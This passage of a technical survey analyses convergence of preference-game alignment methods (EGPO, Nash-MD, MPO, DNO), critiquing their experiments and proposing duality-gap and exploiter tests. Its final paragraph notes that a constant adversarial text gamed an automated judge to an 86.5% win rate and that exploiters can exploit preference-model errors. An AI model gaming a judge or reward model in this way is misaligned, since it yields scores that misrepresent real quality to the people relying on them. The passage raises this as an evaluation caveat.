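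If the gains are consistently smaller than the equation requires, the run probably stopped early. If they match, the policy is close to an equilibrium among the responses it tends to produce. The check cannot detect a better response that the model almost never writes, because the sample will not contain it.

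## What experiments show about convergence

An experiment can track a policy's progress toward equilibrium only if the best reply to that policy can be computed. In a game with ten responses, a few lines of code can do this and give the exact duality gap. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so experiments on language models mostly report measures of quality, such as a win rate against a fixed opponent, a score from another model, or a benchmark result. These measures can improve while the policy circles the equilibrium, and they can level off while it is still far away.

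Win rates give only a lower bound on a model's gap. If any opponent wins a share s of its games against the model, the gap is at least 2s − 1. A model that loses 60% of its games to some opponent therefore has a gap of at least 0.2, whatever its benchmark scores. The gap may be larger, because a model that beats every opponent it was tested against may still lose to one that nobody has trained.

### Small games

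Zhou and colleagues simulated games in which they could compute the gap. They filled a preference table for ten responses with random numbers between 0 and 1, keeping the rule that the two entries for a pair sum to 1, and drew a random reference policy. The chance that one of the ten responses beats the other nine in such a table is 10/2⁹, or about 2%, so nearly every game had a mixed equilibrium and room for circling. With exact updates of a tabular policy, as mentioned earlier, EGPO's gap fell linearly and Nash-MD's levelled off above zero. The other methods behaved as follows:

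- Plain mirror descent on the regularized game did about as well as EGPO at the larger values of τ.
- Nash-MD-PG, the policy-gradient version, converged only when τ was large.
- Online IPO with both responses drawn from the current policy did not converge linearly, even with exact updates. This fits the earlier calculation that such sampling barely moves the logits of rare responses.

Zhou and colleagues remark that plain mirror descent performed comparably even though it has only an average-iterate guarantee. The theorem on magnetic mirror descent explains this, because it guarantees the same update a linear last-iterate rate for step sizes up to about 4τ, and all the step sizes in these runs are within that limit.

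The EGPO paper reports that EGPO's lead was largest at τ = 0.01 and attributes this to that game being close to the original one. But the experiments also included τ = 0.001, which is closer still. The step sizes explain the result better. Near the equilibrium of the three-response cycle, EGPO's advantage per step over plain mirror descent is a fraction of about η/(12τ), so it depends on the ratio of the step size η to the regularization strength τ.

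| τ | η in the simulations | EGPO's faster shrinkage per step, on the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 18% |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 2% |

EGPO also measures the win rates twice per step, so at these settings plain mirror descent would make more progress per measurement. These runs did not include the large steps and small τ at which extragradient's second measurement is worthwhile.

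Zhou and colleagues treat Nash-MD's plateau as confirmation of its theorem, which allows a leftover error at a constant step size. But they gave the reference a weight of 0.125 in the geometric mixture, while the weight in the theorem's algorithm is ητ, which is 0.01 at τ = 0.1 and 0.0002 at τ = 0.01. A larger weight makes the algorithm settle further from the regularized equilibrium. On the cycle with a lopsided reference and τ = 0.1, lowering the weight from 0.125 to 0.01 would cut the final KL error more than a hundredfold. The simulations therefore show a real flaw in Nash-MD with a fixed mixing weight, but they exaggerate the flaw in the version its theorem covers.

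All these plots show the gap of the regularized game. They test the linear rate, but not the other main theorem about EGPO, that a small enough τ brings the last policy close to the original equilibrium. With ten responses, a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the bound 2τ log n allows a policy with zero regularized gap to have a gap of up to 0.46 in the original game.

Zhou and colleagues also ran neural and sampled versions. The neural policy chooses among 100 responses, has three layers with ten hidden units, and takes random noise as input because there is no prompt. The sampled versions estimate each update from 100 samples. The paper's conclusions in the text all come from the exact tabular runs. The sampled runs use much smaller step sizes. At τ = 0.01, the step size for a tabular policy drops from 0.02 with exact updates to 0.0002 with sampled ones. At τ = 0.1, it is 0.1 for the exact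 tabular policy and 0.001 for the sampled neural one. Smaller steps average out noise, as the rearranged noise bound suggests, but they need proportionally more updates.

The small network also resembles a tabular policy, because for a fixed input, adjusting the last layer alone can produce any distribution over the 100 responses. The experiment therefore tests how shared weights change the path of training, but not what happens when the network cannot represent the equilibrium.

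Nash Mirror Prox makes the same updates as EGPO with a slightly different step size, so the exact tabular runs are also evidence for Nash Mirror Prox.

Wang and colleagues motivate MPO with an experiment in Kuhn poker, where the duality gap is also easy to compute. They plot the gap for classic deep reinforcement learning methods and report that the last policy converges poorly even in this simple game. The duality gap is the right measure, but Kuhn poker has no preference table and the result doesn't depend on language models. The poor convergence may also be due to tuning, as PPO's early failures in larger games probably were.

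### Summaries: fourteen models against each other

The Nash-MD experiments used 92,820 human comparisons to train summarization models. The payoffs came from a 3-billion-parameter preference model that agreed with people on about 78% of test pairs. All runs started from the same fine-tuned model, which also served as μ, and the game-based methods used the same settings. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, then compared each pair of finished models.

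The table gives some of the results. Its last column applies the rule 2s − 1 to the toughest opponent among the fourteen models, so it is a lower bound on the gap as PaLM 2 judges it.

| Model | Wins against the initial model | Wins against pure self-play | Gap at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play (mixing weight 0) | 98.3% | – | 0.18 |
| Nash-MD-PG, weight 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% | 0 |
| Nash-MD-PG, weight 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% | 0.15 |
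| Nash-MD-PG, weight 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% | 0.06 |
| Nash-MD-PG, weight 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Opponent always the initial model | 94.3% | 21.1% | 0.70 |
| Moving average (c = 0.999), last model | 97.0% | 44.5% | 0.22 |
| Moving average (c = 0.9995), last model | 96.1% | 36.2% | 0.46 |
| Moving average (c = 0.9995), averaged model | 98.0% | 48.8% | 0.11 |

The model with mixing weight 0.125 beat all thirteen others, including a standard RLHF model (59.8%). It is doubtful that it won because the geometric mixture stopped the circling. If a little mixing were the cause, the model with weight 0.25 should have landed between those with 0.125 and 0.375, but it did worse than both. Differences of several points between single training runs would produce the same uneven pattern.

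Theory does not predict the win either, because mixing the reference policy μ into the opponent moves the fixed point away from the regularized equilibrium. At the τ of 0.008 used in these runs, a model at that equilibrium can lose 59.2% of games only to an opponent whose KL divergence from μ is at least 11.5 nats. Measuring the winning model's divergence from μ would show whether the self-play model could have been at its equilibrium, at least if PaLM 2's preferences resemble those of the preference model.

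Win rates against the initial model are nearly useless for ranking the trained models. They range from 94% to 99%, and RLHF, which has the highest at 99.0%, loses to the 0.125 model. The model trained only against the initial model wins 94.3% of its games against that opponent but about 20% against pure self-play.

In the moving-average runs, the averaged network beat the last one 65.9% of the time with c = 0.9995, a memory of about 2,000 updates, but only 48.0% of the time with c = 0.999. These networks average weights, not policies, and a last model can lose to its average because of gradient noise as well as circling. None of the moving-average models beat pure self-play.

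### Safety training with a moving reference

Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety prompts split equally over three rounds. They scored the results with a published cost model, where lower scores mean safer results, and asked GPT-4o to compare each model with the initial one.

| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost, HH-Harmless | GPT-4o: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
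| Initial | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8 / 26.5 / 21.7% |
| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9 / 19.3 / 10.8% |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5 / 10.9 / 9.6% |
| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1 / 54.2 / 15.7% |

These results all measure response quality. The cost model gives each answer a single number, so it would rank the responses in a cycle and could not show that the policy was cycling through them. The cost was also still falling in the last round, by 2.4 on one dataset and 3.0 on the other, so if cost tracks the policy at all, the policy had not yet settled.

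Wang and colleagues' ablation holds the reference fixed for the whole run. The version with a moving reference did significantly better, which they take as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the regularized equilibrium. A simpler explanation is that a moving reference lets the model get further from its starting point. If a single score nearly describes preferences about safety, three exact rounds at τ = 0.2 amount to about one round at τ ≈ 0.067, so a run with a fixed reference and a third of the penalty might have reached the same cost. Lower cost would then measure how far the model moved toward responses that the cost model rates as safer. Tuning τ for the fixed reference and comparing the two models' gaps would separate the explanations.

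The run without self-play used as many prompts as the self-play run but did much worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the opponent. If the opponent stayed the initial model throughout, as the description suggests, overfitting doesn't easily explain the result, because a model that overfits to an opponent should at least beat that opponent. Counting ties as half a win, this model scored only 57% against the initial model with GPT-4o as judge, compared with 85% for the self-play model. Either it exploited errors of the preference model that GPT-4o doesn't share, or it changed less because its reference stayed fixed.

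They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over four rounds, on 30,000 general prompts. Its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of tasks with right answers, started at 33.16 and was 33.75, 33.72, 33.84 and 33.95 after the four rounds. These scores are useful for checking that training did no harm, but the small rise is not evidence for or against convergence, because a preference equilibrium need not have any particular score on such tasks.

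### EGPO on a 2-billion-parameter model

Zhou and colleagues' language-model experiment comes closer to testing the theory, because the same preference model defines the game in training and judges the finished models. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2 as the judge and another on general instructions for use as both μ and the starting point. They then trained models with six methods on safety prompts for ten epochs at τ = 0.1. For each method, they took the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against μ, and compared checkpoints from different methods head to head on 100 prompts with ten responses each.

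| Method, better checkpoint against μ | Wins against μ | Worst result against another method | Gap at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% | 52.1% | 0 |
| Nash-MD (online IPO form) | 72.9% | 44.6% | 0.11 |
| Plain mirror descent (online IPO form) | 72.8% | 42.6% | 0.15 |
| MPO | 71.9% | 47.9% | 0.04 |
| Online IPO, pairs from the current policy | 66.8% | 33.8% | 0.32 |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 26.2% | 0.48 |

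EGPO did better than the other method in every comparison, but only narrowly against MPO, where its two checkpoints had win rates between 50.6% and 53.1%. With 100 prompts, a margin that small could easily be noise.

EGPO, plain mirror descent and online IPO all aim for the regularized equilibrium with the same μ, τ and judge, and in the tabular game that equilibrium is unique. If all three had reached it, they would tie. The table shows that EGPO beats plain mirror descent about 57% of the time and online IPO about 66% of the time, so at most one of the three reached the equilibrium.

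Anyone with the weights could also check whether EGPO reached the regularized equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the policy's win rate against the reference policy μ equals 1/2 plus τ times the sum of the KL divergences between the two policies in each direction. A win rate of 77.4% at τ = 0.1 would therefore require the divergences to sum to about 2.7 nats over a whole response of up to 64 tokens. Estimating this sum from samples would take an afternoon, and a value far from 2.7 would show that EGPO had not reached the equilibrium.

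EGPO's lead over plain mirror descent is hard to explain. The two did about equally well in the exact simulations at τ = 0.1, and their updates are nearly the same for small steps. Yet after one epoch, with the same learning rate and the same sampling of pairs, EGPO had a 62.5% win rate against μ, while plain mirror descent had 55.5%. Extragradient's protection against circling could hardly matter that early. EGPO may simply move faster because of how the trial step passes through the optimizer.

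EGPO's win rate against μ climbs to 76.9% by epoch 5 and then stays between 74.9% and 77.4%, but this plateau doesn't establish that the policy converged. The learning rate decays over the run, which would flatten the curve wherever the policy was, and a policy can keep changing while beating the same fixed opponent equally often. Comparing epoch 5 with epoch 8 of the same method would help, but the pairwise table leaves those cells blank. MPO's win rate stays near 58% for six epochs, jumps to 71.9% in the seventh and falls back to 66.3% by the tenth. A replacement of its frozen opponent and reference might explain this pattern.

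The results in the table are transitive, with EGPO first, followed by MPO, Nash-MD, plain mirror descent, online IPO, Nash-MD-PG and μ. Zhou and colleagues say that the preference model shows non-transitive behaviour, because MPO does worse than Nash-MD against μ but beats Nash-MD head to head. That is not a cycle, which would require μ to beat one of the two methods, and both easily beat μ.

The pattern could arise even if each response had a single score. Suppose that μ's answers score 0 on two prompts, Nash-MD's score 2 and 1, and MPO's score 10 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Nash-MD then beats μ 81% of the time on average and MPO beats μ 75% of the time, while MPO beats Nash-MD 63% of the time. Averaging over prompts alone can produce the reversal. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that these trained models encountered cyclic preferences, the case in which the methods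 differ in theory.

### What benchmark gains can and cannot reveal

The independent study of DNO, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reports three iterations on two models, with GPT-4o both supplying the ratings and judging the results. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, 41.6% and 45.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and from 6.8% to 9.9%, 13.6% and 18.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each figure comes from one run. These steady gains are compatible with convergence, improvement on a single scale, or the early part of a slow cycle.

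Benchmarks can still refute a claim of equilibrium. The tabular theorems guarantee a policy that no other policy beats, including one that answers like GPT-4o. Without the length adjustment, the final Mistral model won 18.5% of its games against GPT-4o, so its gap under that judge is at least 0.63. The final Llama model won 48.3%, with a standard error of 1.8 points, which is consistent with parity against that one opponent. A small network may be unable to write GPT-4o's answers, but the tabular theorems no longer hold if the Mistral model faces only opponents of its own size.

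The study also counts how often the student's own response, rather than GPT-4o's, was the better response in a training pair. For Llama, this share rose from 49% to 72%. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* explicitly rejects the count as a test of whether the student is approaching equilibrium. The procedure compares five student responses with one from GPT-4o and applies a looser margin when the student wins, so the count partly reflects the selection rule.

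One of its ablations bears on circling. DNO carries over some training pairs from earlier iterations, up to 30% of the previous iteration's and 15% of those from the one before. Removing them lowered the length-controlled win rate from 44.9% to 35.0%, compared with a matched run, and the raw win rate from 45.1% to 41.6%. The suggested reason is that without the old pairs, the model returns to behaviour that earlier rounds had penalized. Circling in a preference game would look much like this, and the old pairs act a little like the past opponents in fictitious play. The drop could also have other causes, such as fewer updates or a change in response length. A head-to-head comparison between the final model trained without old pairs and its own first iteration would distinguish forgetting from slower learning.

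Evaluating at a low sampling temperature changes the policy being tested. These runs generated benchmark answers at temperature 0.001, which almost always picks the most likely token. A policy that had learned to balance three responses equally would then give the same one every time, and its gap on the three-response cycle would jump from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with mild truncation, which stays much closer to the trained policy. Near-greedy answers are fine for measuring how good a model's most likely response is, but they provide little evidence about a mixed equilibrium.

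For ONPO, Zhang and colleagues report relative gains over the strongest competing method on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 21.2% with a Mistral model and 9.9% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They say that the uniform mixture could be deployed when a run has only three iterations, but they deploy the last policy because that is common practice. Beating other methods' last policies is weak evidence of whether the last policy or the mixture is closer to equilibrium. They don't compare the two directly, which would take little compute with only three models. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* acknowledges that it also omits this comparison for DNO and that it did not test intransitive preferences.

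### Estimating a language model's gap

Neither of the two pairwise tables includes an opponent trained to beat a finished model, so both give only floors. The missing measurement is practical, and the regularized gap doesn't require training anyone. The best reply to π in the regularized game is proportional to μ(y) exp(w(y)/τ), and substituting it into the payoff gives

Gap_τ(π) = 2τ KL(π‖best reply to π).

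For each response sampled from the model, compute

g(y) = w(y)/τ − log(π(y)/μ(y)).

The KL divergence is then the logarithm of the average of exp(g), minus the average of g. It is zero at the regularized equilibrium, where g is the same for every response, so it gives a numerical version of the equilibrium check from the previous section. On the three-response cycle with a uniform μ and τ = 0.1, the policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has g values of about 4.59, 4.04 and 6.54. Its regularized gap is 0.105, compared with 0.25 in the original game.

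Comparing all pairs of 64 responses takes 2,016 calls to the preference model per prompt, or about 200,000 for 100 prompts. Dividing by τ magnifies errors in the win rates. With 64 sampled opponents, these errors could add as much as 0.04 to the estimated gap at τ = 0.1, and at τ = 0.01 the estimate would be mostly noise. Like the earlier check, this one also misses strong responses that the model almost never writes.

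The original gap has no such formula, and the natural test is to train an exploiter, as researchers do for games like Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe:

1. Freeze the finished model and use it as the only opponent.
2. Train a second model with the win rate against the frozen one as its reward. Since the opponent no longer moves, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. Compare the two on new prompts. If the exploiter wins a share s, the gap is at least 2s − 1.

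Step 3 takes less work than the other steps. With 1,000 comparisons on separate prompts, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.03, so an exploiter that wins 55% of the time would be clearly detectable.

If an exploiter fails to beat a model, that is only weak evidence that the model can't be exploited. In the summarization experiment, the run whose only opponent was the initial model was in effect an exploiter of that model, with a KL penalty. It beat the initial model 94.3% of the time, but every other trained model in the comparison did so more often. A careful test would therefore start exploiters from several models, include all earlier checkpoints as opponents, and first confirm that the method can find a weakness in a model known to have one.

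An exploiter can also win by exploiting an error in the preference model. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* cites a result in which a system that always returned the same adversarial text reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. If a preference model has a similar flaw, a good exploiter will find it, and the measured gap will be large for any sensible policy. A second judge that took no part in training can help identify the cause. If it also prefers the exploiter's answers, the frozen policy has a real weakness; otherwise, the exploiter has found an error in the preference model, and the equilibrium of the trained game probably contains that error too.
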